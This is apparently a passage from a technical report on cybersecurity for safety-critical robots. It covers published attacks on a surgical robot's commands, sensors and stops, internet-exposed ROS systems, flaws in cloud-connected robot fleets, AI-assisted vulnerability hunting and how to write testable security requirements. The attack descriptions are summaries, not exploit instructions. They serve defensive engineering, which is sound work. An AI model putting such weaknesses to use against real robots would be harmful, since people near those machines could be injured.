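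If the detector runs on the same computer as the intruder, the intruder can still change commands after the detector has checked them. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore propose putting the detector in trusted hardware just before the motors, but they had not built this, and the small processor already there may be too weak for the calculation. Each entry in the dependency list should therefore record both that a command is checked and what lies between the check and the motor.

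### Sensor readings that look normal

Alemzadeh and colleagues concentrated on commands sent to the robot. The readings it sends back can also be false, and a detector that examines only commands cannot detect them. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied both directions on the same type of robot. They inserted false target positions, motor commands or joint readings into recordings of a real Raven II, which included measurements from accurate external encoders. They then tested how large the resulting error at the instrument tip had to be before a monitor could detect it. Their benchmark was 1 millimetre, the largest error they considered clinically acceptable.

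The answer depended on which signals the monitor compared:

- Comparing the requested position with the reported one revealed false motor commands from an error of 0.53 millimetres. False target positions went unnoticed up to 2.85 millimetres, because the robot faithfully follows a false target and the two positions soon agree again.
- Comparing the motor's effort with the reported movement revealed false joint readings from 0.81 millimetres.

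Neither comparison alone was enough for all three kinds of tampering, so a robot's designer would need both. Even with both, false target positions could cause errors well above 1 millimetre.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network to find false joint readings. They counted an error as detectable if the network gave tampered data a higher score than clean data in nine comparisons out of ten. By this standard, it could detect a sudden error of 0.14 millimetres, but a gradual error only once it reached 1.3 millimetres. A real monitor also needs a threshold for sounding the alarm, which was harder to set. The monitor makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm in one decision out of 1,000 would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. At the alarm rates the researchers could estimate from their data, the network had no usable threshold for any kind of false reading they tried.

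Wear makes detection harder still, because the cables that move the Raven II's joints stretch. Under a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position in six hours without any attack. A separate test that compared data over hours could distinguish this drift from some false readings, but it needed an external encoder and gave no protection against an attacker who could change both signals it compared. All the tampering took place in recorded data, so the study measured what a monitor can detect but not how an attacked robot would behave.

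A surgeon watching the instrument may notice that something is wrong, but a robot that works by itself has no such observer. Its controller may move the robot to correct an error that exists only in the data. The same can happen if the sensor reads correctly but the stored calibration is wrong, as Quarta and colleagues point out for the ABB arm. A controller that supervises speed and position may detect the unexpected movement and stop the robot. A sensor's entry on the list therefore has to include the cable or network that carries its readings and the stored values that convert them into positions.

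### Stops that must work and must not be misused

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), published a year before the detector study, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the link between the surgeon's console and the Raven II. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks on a pegboard, a simplified form of a standard exercise for surgeons, while the researchers interfered with the messages. The paper reports times for three participants, who needed 33 to 65 seconds with no added delay and between 72 seconds and more than 12 minutes with delays of various lengths. When the researchers altered the commands, participants adapted within about a second and a half, even if the arms had swapped roles or moved the wrong way. Some combinations of changes still made people drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop.

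The most important result for safety was that an attacker could trigger the Raven II's automatic stop even though it worked as designed. The robot halts whenever a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. (Bonaci and colleagues call this a software emergency stop, but on an industrial robot it would count as a protective stop because the robot triggers it.) The robot accepted correctly formatted messages from any sender, so one false message asking for a forbidden movement was enough to stop it. By repeating such messages, the researchers could keep anyone from resetting the robot, which would have made surgery impossible.

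A robot's stops must therefore work every time someone entitled to use them does so, and strangers sending messages from elsewhere must not be able to trigger or block them. Anyone near the robot should be entitled to use them, since a visitor who sees a colleague in danger has as much reason to press the button as the operator does.

Quarta and colleagues argue that when a pendant sends its emergency stop by radio or through ordinary software, someone who can interfere with the messages could either force a working robot to stop or prevent the operator's stop from arriving. They inferred this from the design of such pendants and did not test it.

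Over a radio link, preventing unwanted stops conflicts with making sure genuine ones get through. If the robot halts when messages stop arriving, anyone who can jam the radio can stop it, but if it carries on, jamming can block a genuine stop command. Encryption does not solve this, because a jammer does not need to read or forge messages. Halting is clearly better for a low transport platform, but the designers of a surgical robot with instruments inside a patient have to compare the harm from an unwanted stop with the harm from a missed one.

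Authentication resolves part of the conflict, since a robot that can recognise its own console can ignore commands from anyone else. Bonaci and colleagues consider it the minimum for any remotely operated robot on a public network. To estimate the computing resources such protection would need, they encrypted the console's messages on a separate computer and measured about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory use and no noticeable increase in processor load. This is encouraging, but the test measured encryption, which hides a message, rather than authentication. They did not repeat their attacks against a protected Raven II, and they expected that encrypting the robot's video might slow it down too much.

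Authentication can itself prevent a stop, because the robot may reject a genuine stop message if a key has expired. This is a reason to keep a wired stop button, which needs no key, on a robot that also has a remote stop.

The trace should also cover how a robot restarts. After an emergency stop, MiR's platform stays still until somebody has released every emergency stop button and pressed the restart button on the robot, so a message alone should not set it moving. After a protective stop, it needs only a clear field to restart. The scanners and the safety program therefore control both when the robot stops and when it restarts, and false data could make it start too soon.

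### Older laboratory results and newer robots

Most of these experiments are old and cover few machines. The surgical results all come from one type of research robot not in clinical use. Quarta and colleagues tested one ABB arm, although they confirmed with ABB that their findings also applied to the latest version of its software at the time. They found that controllers from several other large manufacturers have a similar structure, but caution that this does not mean they have the same vulnerabilities. ABB has since introduced controllers that can receive emergency stops as messages over safety protocols, so a dependency list for the older arm would be wrong for a newer one.

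Later evidence confirms some of the dependencies better than others. For stored settings, there are results for commercial robots from two manufacturers, Universal Robots and MiR. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extends the concern about the MiR100 to the MiR200, MiR250, MiR500 and MiR1000 and to MiR's fleet-management software. It lists vulnerabilities that could give an intruder control of a robot, but it does not show that each model would fail to stop for a person.

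Newer flaws also show that intruders may still find ways into a mobile robot's ordinary computer. MiR's *MSA-16* describes a vulnerability with a 2025 CVE number, found by a Lockheed Martin security team, that let a logged-in user run operating system commands on robots with software older than version 3.0.0. An owner who already had a dependency list could look up which safety functions rely on that computer. Without one, the owner would have to work this out while the robots were still running, or switch them off first.

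## Judging who can reach the robot and how likely an attack is

A dependency list marks everything on a robot that somebody could change by sending data. Some of those changes require standing beside the robot, while others require only an internet connection. Engineers decide which risks to deal with first by describing possible attackers' access, skill and motive, and looking at how often such attacks have happened.

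### How close an attacker has to be

Access determines how many people could try an attack and how many robots each of them could affect:

| Access | Who may have it | Robots within reach at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touching the robot | Workers, visitors, service technicians | Usually one |
| Within radio range | Anyone nearby, even behind a wall | The few in range |
| On the same network | Anyone using the site's network, or controlling a computer on it | Up to all the robots on the site |
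| Anywhere, through the internet or the maker's cloud service | Anyone with an internet connection | Up to every robot of that model |

Someone who can touch a robot can usually see who is near it and could time an attack to hurt a particular person, but they also risk being caught. A remote attacker may see only what the robot's own cameras and sensors show, so whether the robot hits anybody depends largely on chance. The chance of hitting someone rises with the number of robots the attacker moves. If one robot in 100 has somebody within reach at any given moment, and no safety function intervenes, an attacker who moves one robot has a 1% chance of finding a person in the way, while one who moves 1,000 at once can expect to find about ten.

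The CVSS severity scale records the access an attacker needs as an "attack vector" with four values. "Physical" means touching the device, and "local" means the attacker can already run something on its computer. "Adjacent" means being within radio range or on the same local network, while "network" means the attacker can connect from farther away. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, applies the "adjacent" rating to flaws in a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a British news site.

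Owners can easily misjudge these levels. The Vision 60 carries its own Wi-Fi network, so an attacker on "the same network" may be a passer-by. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, one of which lets an attacker in over Bluetooth. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examines a robot lawnmower with its own mobile data connection, which bypasses the owner's Wi-Fi and any protection on it, so an owner who considered only the home network would miss that route.

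### Skill and motive

Some attacks need hardly any skill. GCVE (2020), a public vulnerability database, reports built-in login details for the control page of MiR's mobile robots, which put the robots within reach of entry-level attackers. Making such a robot dangerous is harder than driving it, because the intruder would also have to disable its person detection. An unskilled intruder can still be dangerous if they don't realise that a machine is real or that someone is standing next to it.

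Few of the usual motives for attacking a robot require anyone to get hurt. A person spying through a vacuum cleaner's camera wants it to keep cleaning as normal. Ransomware makes a system unusable until the victim pays, so it mainly affects availability. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention an early demonstration of ransomware for Universal Robots arms. However, someone with a grudge, or a state that wants to sabotage an industry, may intend physical damage. Employees with a grudge are a particular concern because they may already have the necessary access and knowledge.

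Attackers can injure people without intending to, though. Someone who stops a balancing robot to extort money could make it fall on a person, and a prankster who drives a heavy platform through a warehouse could hit a worker if the platform's person detection were off.

An owner can work out fairly completely who can reach the robot from the dependency list and a plan of the network. The skill an attack requires is harder to judge because it can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a working method. Attackers' motives are mostly guesswork. It therefore makes sense to set priorities mainly by who can reach a function and how badly the robot could hurt someone if that function failed.

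### Robots on the open internet

Between December 2017 and January 2018, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched about 3.7 billion public internet addresses for robots. They looked for the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes data between a robot's programs and is widespread in research. Its designers deliberately left out security mechanisms, so an exposed ROS system trusts any program that connects to it. Three scans gave these results:

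| What the computer appeared to be running | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real robot | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| A simulated robot | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| ROS with nothing attached | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Other or unclear | 27 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

The computers were in 28 countries, and more than 70% had addresses belonging to universities or research institutions. Two of the robots belonged to the researchers themselves, who had not meant to put either online.

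DeMarinis and colleagues counted a system as a real robot if the names of its data channels suggested both a sensor and something that moves, with no sign of a simulator. The counts are approximate because they didn't connect to those channels, since a command to an active robot might endanger somebody. To check that an exposed robot could be controlled over the internet, they got permission from a research group at a US university, viewed its robot's camera images remotely and moved the robot.

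*Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles (Short)* (2024) reports new scans that found over 190 exposed ROS systems on average, nearly 60% more than six years earlier. Cleaning robots, such as ILIFE vacuums, probably account for the increase, since the number without them was close to the earlier one. Exposure had therefore spread from laboratories to household products, while laboratories had apparently not become much more careful.

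These numbers are small for the whole internet, but the scans detect only ROS systems that answer directly at a public address, so they would miss most factory arms, which use other software. DeMarinis and colleagues cite earlier work in which the team that attacked the ABB arm found 28 industrial robots through public search engines. The team also found thousands of industrial routers that give remote access to the machines behind them. In the team's survey of robotics specialists, 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. Robots behind a router do not show up in a search for robots, which may be why exposure appears so much higher in the survey than in the count of 28.

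Someone who finds an exposed machine cannot always warn its owner. DeMarinis and colleagues contacted the owners of all the robots they found, but the owners of industrial control systems, a much broader category than robots, can be harder to identify. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of the roughly 134,000 exposed control systems observed are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address is often registered to a telecommunications provider. The owner of a robot with a mobile data connection could be just as hard to trace.

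### One flaw, a whole fleet

Many home robots don't appear in internet scans because they only make outgoing connections to their maker's cloud service. Anyone who can misuse that service may still be able to reach all of them. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will therefore target cloud services, login credentials and update channels.

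Each Shark robot vacuum had a digital certificate that identified it to the cloud service. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher using the name tokay0 found that a certificate from one vacuum also let its holder send commands to other vacuums in the same cloud region. The researcher bought two vacuums and took control of one using the certificate from the other. On models with the necessary hardware, this also gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

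Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of these gave a reply associated with the command feature. This is an estimate of how many vacuums an attacker might have reached. There is no public evidence that attackers used the flaw.

Each Shark robot had its own credential, but to protect the fleet, the cloud service also needed to check what each credential allowed its holder to do. Central control did make the repair quick. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026 without owners having to install anything, whereas owners of older MiR robots had to change the safety controller's password one robot at a time.

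Other fleets have had similar problems. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the fleet was open to remote takeover. It cites an investigation by The Verge, which found that researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active robot the company had sold. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed camera images, sound and home maps from thousands of DJI vacuums until the company issued automatic patches.

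These robots are too small to do much physical damage, so the main harm would be to privacy. The same arrangement on heavier machines would be more serious, especially because a camera lets a remote attacker see whether anyone is nearby.

### A database of known flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results from data up to 16 November:

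| Group of records | Finding | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,134 assessed records | Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| All 1,134 assessed records | Attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 robot records | Open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 robot records | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
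| 255 robot records | Could seriously affect physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

The other 229 assessed records presumably need what CVSS calls local access.

Locks and fences therefore offer little protection against most of the known flaws. However, the 79.1% is a share of flaws, not robots, and a flaw in a single research prototype counts as much as one in a product with 100,000 owners. Researchers may also prefer to look for flaws that work from a distance because those attract more attention. An owner cannot use the database to determine how likely a particular robot is to be open to remote attack.

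A flaw without a confirmed fix may still have been fixed, but robots compare badly with AI software, where 90% of flaws have confirmed fixes. Owners would probably most like to know how many flaws are at once dangerous, easy to reach and unfixed, but the totals do not show this. For example, 88 of the robot records fall outside the group of 167, so that group could include all of the 81 safety-relevant flaws or none of them.

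The group has close links to VicOne, a subsidiary of Trend Micro that sells security software and services. VicOne helped to build the database, and the group's profile on CTFtime, a website about hacking contests, credits researchers from VicOne's laboratory with organising its event. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the group as "vendor-neutral". The link matters most for the count of 81 flaws that could affect physical safety, because that count is based on the group's own judgement, not observed attacks. Outsiders can check whether a flaw requires a login much more easily than whether it could lead to a serious injury.

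### AI tools and the skill barrier

Robots long had some protection from their own obscurity, since attacking one took knowledge of unusual software and hardware. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI removes this obstacle. They gave an AI agent called CAI only the product names of three consumer robots, and it then searched for ways in while human operators guided it and intervened for safety. They report 38 flaws, and rated 30 of them critical or high in severity:

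| Robot | Flaws | Main physical concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | An intruder could send commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | It accepted motor commands over Bluetooth without authentication |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Someone nearby might be able to turn off the suction that holds it to the glass |

The researchers estimate that the AI-assisted assessments took about 7 hours, compared with 33 hours for human experts, and were three to five times faster for each robot. They acknowledge that the AI tool's times are approximate, not controlled measurements. For the exoskeleton, an outside human-led team obtained similar results in about 5 hours. The 33-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, even allowing for several specialists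 working in parallel.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the security company that develops CAI, so they have an interest in the tool's success. Some of the 38 flaws are also less certain than others. The researchers found two flaws in the exoskeleton by reading code and had no working demonstration of them, and one flaw in the window cleaner appeared only once. They also suspected an error that could reverse the exoskeleton's motors, but did not confirm it.

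Specialists guided the agent in the study, and nobody tested whether a beginner could get the same results. The study therefore does not establish the claim, made by one of its contributors writing for IOActive (2026), that the skill barrier "no longer exists". The study's weaker conclusion, that AI makes specialists faster, is plausible and has support from outside robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs.

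Many of the 38 flaws were simple, which may be the most worrying thing about them. All three robots lacked authentication or used default login details in some part of the system, and a competent tester could have found these flaws without AI. Manufacturers could use the same AI tools before selling a robot, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend. Faster discovery favours attackers mainly when a manufacturer does not look for flaws or, like Hypershell, declines to receive reports of them.

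### Harm on record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hacked robot injuring anyone, but intruders have taken control of robots. In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers and chased a dog with one. Later that year, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated a way to hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and use their cameras and microphones, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recount. The hijackers evidently wanted to frighten or amuse, and a vacuum cleaner is too light to do much more. But they moved the robots around occupied rooms, where a heavier machine might have hurt somebody.

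The best-known attack on a safety system took place at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Intruders got into the plant's network and put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers that shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. The controllers detected an error and went to their safe state, which stopped the plant and led to the discovery of the attack. Nobody was hurt. The controllers had a physical key switch that can prevent reprogramming, but it was in the programming position.

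Triton is evidence that some attackers have the skill and the will to tamper with a safety controller. It is weaker evidence about robots, because a petrochemical plant is a strategic target where a failure could kill many people, and few robots would justify so much effort. But an attack on a robot may need much less effort, since the MiR100's safety controller had a default password.

A 2025 review found no major public attack on humanoid robots, and later reports do not clearly show one. The security company Rescana's alert about the Unitree G1 flaws refers to "active exploitation" in its headline, but according to the text, only security researchers had used them. VicOne (2026) counts more than 20 public incidents and vulnerability disclosures involving robots and similar AI-controlled machines in 18 months. Because this total combines attacks with reports of flaws, it does not show how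 many attacks there were.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Sceptics can point to this record and to the business interests of the companies that warn about robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small. Radical Notion's *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities* lists 33 flaws in ROS since 2020. Working attack methods are public for 22 of them, yet none is in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. If robots were attractive targets, criminals would probably have used some of those 22 by now.

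That catalogue is likely to miss attacks on robots, however. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for their 38 flaws, so none of these could enter the catalogue even if criminals exploited them. Roughly half of the robot flaws in the new database have no confirmed fix, so they might not meet the requirement for a remedy. An attack can also look like an ordinary malfunction, and few people would look for an intruder after an accident.

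Direct measurements of attempted attacks are rare. DeMarinis and colleagues put a computer on the internet to record scans for ROS, and during their study it recorded only their own. They called this result far from conclusive because they had only one such computer.

Even a record of no injuries would be limited evidence. Suppose that a million connected robots ran for a year, that hacking injured nobody, and that investigators would have recognised any such injury. Under the statistical "rule of three", if something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Here, that would be about 3 injuries per million robots a year. But the rule assumes that trials are independent and conditions are constant, and neither assumption holds for attacks.

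The lack of recorded injuries is reasonable evidence that few people have tried to hurt anyone through a robot. An attempt could still succeed, since researchers have disabled protections on the MiR100 and on Universal Robots arms. The sceptics are probably right about the risk of injury from a light vacuum cleaner, and about a fenced arm with wired stops and no outside connection. But if someone could change a heavy mobile robot's person-detection settings over a network, the possible injury is severe enough that its owner should protect those settings without waiting for a recorded attack.

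## Writing the security requirements and choosing protections

A security requirement is a testable statement of what an attacker must not be able to do to a system. For example, "No message from the factory network can change the size of a protective field" is a requirement because a tester can send such messages and then measure the field, whereas "The robot is secure against tampering" is too vague to test.

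### Analysing safety and security together

An engineer who writes requirements straight from the dependency list can easily overlook how the parts interact. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts instead from the commands that control a machine. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that older methods looked for accidents caused by a failed component. STPA also covers harm from components that work correctly but interact badly. This suits tampering, since a robot with a false field size has no broken part.

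The analysts draw the system's boundary and list everything inside it that affects safety, including people. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, were given when it should not be, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. They then look for what could cause the dangerous cases and write requirements that prevent those causes.

Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec applies similar steps to deliberate interference. It focuses on vulnerabilities rather than particular threats. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), this is because controlling one vulnerability can reduce several threats and because threats keep changing.

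For the command that stops a low transport platform, the analysis might give the following:

| What goes wrong with the stop | What happens | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is missing | The platform drives into someone | Nobody can change the safety program or the protective fields over a network |
| It comes without a reason | The platform blocks an aisle | Only the platform's own sensors and its stop buttons can trigger a stop |
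| It comes too late | The platform brakes but still reaches the person | Security checks never delay the stop beyond a fixed limit |
| It ends too soon | The platform restarts while someone is reaching under it | No network message can end a stop |

A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, links each abstract command to the real components that carry it, so that a requirement applies to a particular cable or computer. Other methods that analyse safety and security together work through the robot part by part. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), a study of software updates in vehicles, cites a comparison that found STPA-Sec stronger on people and organisations than CHASSIS, a method based on information flows and possible misuse. All of these methods depend on what the analysts know about the system, and analysts who don't know that two devices share a network will miss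 the requirement to separate them.

Some engineers prefer to keep the safety and security analyses separate. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) mentions guidance to build a security perimeter and do the safety analysis inside it. This approach is simpler and lets safety engineers keep assuming that nobody is trying to cause harm. It is reasonable for a fenced arm with one network cable. It is less suitable for a mobile robot with its own Wi-Fi, because the perimeter moves with the robot and a single shared password can let anyone nearby through it.

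### A template and three worked requirements

*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 89 papers relevant to humanoid security, proposes controls for every interface between a robot's parts. Each interface should restrict who can communicate and what they can send, enforce safe bounds on what is sent, and keep a record. For a safety function, the engineer also has to specify how quickly the function must react and what happens if messages stop arriving.

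The table applies such a template to an imaginary robot arm that slows and stops as people approach. The time limits are only examples.

| | Emergency stop | Speed limit of 250 mm/s during programming | Distance keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may command it | Anyone who can reach a button, without logging in | The safety controller, whenever the arm is in manual mode | The safety controller, using its own scanners |
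| Who may change it | A technician at the control cabinet; nobody over a network | A named safety engineer, after turning a key at the robot | A named safety engineer, after turning a key at the robot |
| Proof of origin | Wired button: its own circuit. Wireless button: a secret key shared only with this robot | A digital signature on the settings | A checksum made with a secret key on every scanner reading |
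| Proof of freshness | The wireless button sends a new numbered message every 20 ms | The controller refuses settings older than its current ones | The controller refuses repeated or out-of-order readings |
| Longest delay | 100 ms from pressing the button to the start of braking | 50 ms from exceeding the limit to the start of braking | 100 ms from a person entering the field to the start of braking |
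| If the connection fails | The wired button still works; the arm stops after 80 ms without a valid wireless message | The limit still applies, because the safety controller stores it | Protective stop |
| Record | Time, button, and who restarted the arm | Old value, new value, and who changed it | Every stop and every rejected reading |
| Test | Press each button while the network is overloaded and while the radio link is down | Offer the controller unsigned, altered and outdated settings | Supply altered, repeated and missing readings, and time the slowest reaction |

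The wireless button's timeout is shorter than its longest allowed delay of 100 milliseconds so that the arm still responds in time if the radio link fails just as somebody presses the button. The arm detects the lost signal within 80 milliseconds, which leaves 20 to start braking. A longer timeout would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but it would break the 100-millisecond limit when the link fails this way.

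Freshness needs its own requirement because a genuine message can be out of date. A scanner reading from a minute ago may show an empty floor where somebody is now standing. PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile* describes how PROFIsafe, a widely used safety protocol, deals with this. The sender numbers its messages, both ends run a timer, each device has a unique codename, and a checksum reveals damaged data. If any check fails, the receiver treats the connection as failed.

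These checks are designed to catch accidental errors. The codename isn't a secret, and anyone can calculate an ordinary checksum for false data, so neither proves who sent a message. Proving that requires a secret key. *Protecting PROFINET cyclic real time traffic* proposes a checksum calculated with a key that only the two devices share. It leaves the data unencrypted because encrypting whole messages would slow down small industrial devices too much. That is reasonable for a stop command, which doesn't need to be secret.

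### What a delay costs in distance

Every security check takes time, and a robot that keeps its distance has to make up for that time with space. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the formula for the smallest safe distance between a moving robot and a person, most of which Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace into the 2025 robot standard along with other parts of the specification. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out as a sum of six terms:

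S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the first three terms depend on only four quantities, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) shows. These are the person's speed v_h, the robot's speed v_r, its reaction time T and its deceleration a:

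S = v_h × (T + v_r/a) + v_r × T + v_r²/(2a) + allowances

The reaction time appears twice, because both the person and the robot keep moving while the robot's computers are still working. An additional delay therefore costs:

extra distance = (v_h + v_r) × extra delay

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's standard walking speed, while the robot approaches at 1.0 metre per second. Their combined speed is 2.6 metres per second, so a check that takes 5 milliseconds adds 13 millimetres to the required separation distance. A delay of 100 milliseconds adds 260 millimetres.

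To see how much this matters, assume that the robot originally reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and leave out the allowances. If there is no room for a larger distance, the robot has to slow down instead:

| Added delay | Distance needed at 1.0 m/s | Highest speed if the distance stays at 1.31 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.31 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 5 ms | 1.32 m | 0.99 m/s |
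| 100 ms | 1.57 m | 0.82 m/s |

An owner would hardly notice a check that adds a 5-millisecond delay. A 100-millisecond delay would reduce the robot's speed by 18%, and a production manager might well ask to have the check removed.

Reaction time includes everything between a person's arrival and the start of braking. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) includes the time for collecting sensor data and processing it on a nearby server or in the cloud. Moving person detection off the robot can therefore add far more to its stopping distance than authenticating its messages does. The limit also has to cover the slowest reaction, because a person may step out during a 200-millisecond delay even if the average is 5 milliseconds.

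### Shah's nine challenges as a checklist

Once the requirements exist, the engineer can check them for gaps against the nine challenges in Shah's review of robot security:

| Shah's challenge | Question for the robot |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Integrity and authenticity of commands, even in transit | Does the robot reject a command that someone has forged or changed on the way? |
| 2. Tamper-resistant logs | Could an intruder in the movement controller erase the record of a stop? |
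| 3. Secure communication channels | Who can read, change or add messages on each cable and radio link? |
| 4. Remote operation by authorised people only | Does each remote operator have a separate credential that the owner can withdraw? |
| 5. Jamming and signal saturation | What does the robot do if something blinds a scanner or blocks the radio? |
| 6. Authentic parts, including cables | Does the robot notice that someone has swapped a sensor? |
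| 7. Valid calibration of every component | Does the robot still start if a sensor's calibration is out of date? |
| 8. Integrity of calibration certificates and stored settings | Can anyone change a calibration value without a valid signature? |
| 9. Secure start-up | Does the robot check its programs, parts and calibration before it moves? |

A workshop calibrates a sensor against a reference device, which was itself calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national measurement institute. Shah points out that if one reference device is wrong, everything below it in the chain needs recalibrating. A hospital may reasonably demand evidence of the whole chain for a surgical robot. A warehouse owner will probably have to accept the scanner maker's certificate, and would do better to prevent changes to the calibration values stored in the robot.

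The list does not cover delay or the safe state. A robot could satisfy all nine points and authenticate every command, yet still stop half a second too late. Shah asks whether people can shut down a compromised robot "securely and safely", but does not answer the question.

### What each protection can and cannot do

An independent safety controller keeps enforcing limits after an intruder takes over the movement controller, but its independence depends on how the designer connects it. Zhu and colleagues report that anyone on the MiR100's Wi-Fi could reach its safety controller because the networks were not separated, and that the Wi-Fi had a default password. A key switch that blocks reprogramming is a stronger barrier, provided that technicians turn it back after they finish programming. When the Triton malware hit a Saudi plant, the switch was in the programming position.

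Wired stops are the hardest protection to defeat remotely, because no message can close a contact that a person has opened. But they can only cut the power, so speed limits and protective fields need other protection.

Separating networks reduces the number of people who can reach a safety function. The scanners and safety controller can have their own network, with a firewall that lets through only a few listed types of message from the factory network. The firewall can't detect whether a permitted message is harmful. It also doesn't block attacks from a technician's infected laptop connected inside the safety network, and a remote service connection may bypass it.

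Authenticating commands keeps strangers from controlling the robot, but it verifies only which key produced a message, not the sender's intentions. An intruder who has taken over the fleet management software can still send commands that the robot will obey, so the safety controller must check every command against its own limits, whatever its source. Shah also recommends limiting how many commands a robot processes, based on the Raven II experiments, because too many can make it behave abnormally.

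Encryption protects data only while its keys stay secret, so the keys need protection as well. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examined a Unitree G1 whose maker had encrypted its configuration in two layers. The keys were static, so the configuration could be decrypted away from the robot. A buyer who asked only whether the robot had encryption would not learn of this weakness.

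With signed updates, the robot installs only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An old update still has a valid signature after researchers find vulnerabilities in it, so the robot should also block a return to an earlier version unless someone at the machine authorises it.

Secure boot applies the same idea each time the robot switches on, with each program verifying the next before running it. Shah would extend the check to connected parts and calibration. The check can't detect tampering that happens after start-up, and industrial robots often run almost without a break, so months may pass between checks. A requirement could set a maximum time between restarts, or have the safety controller recheck its program while the robot stands still.

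Protecting settings and calibration combines several of these measures. The controller accepts a new value only if it has a valid signature and someone turns a key at the robot. It also displays a checksum that an inspector can compare with the approved one. Simple limits can catch some wrong values that have a valid signature. For example, a controller could refuse any protective field shorter than the robot's braking distance.

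For most mobile robots and robot arms, the first step should be to make the safety program and its settings unreachable from ordinary networks. This protects them even if a password leaks or the movement controller has an undiscovered flaw. The next step is to authenticate the messages that have to cross a network.

### SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2

The original Robot Operating System trusted any program that connected to it, but its successor, ROS 2, can restrict which programs it trusts. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes ROS 2 as the de facto standard for modern robot software. The software on a ROS 2 robot consists of many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels, called topics. For example, one node might publish driving commands on a topic, and the node that controls the wheels would read them.

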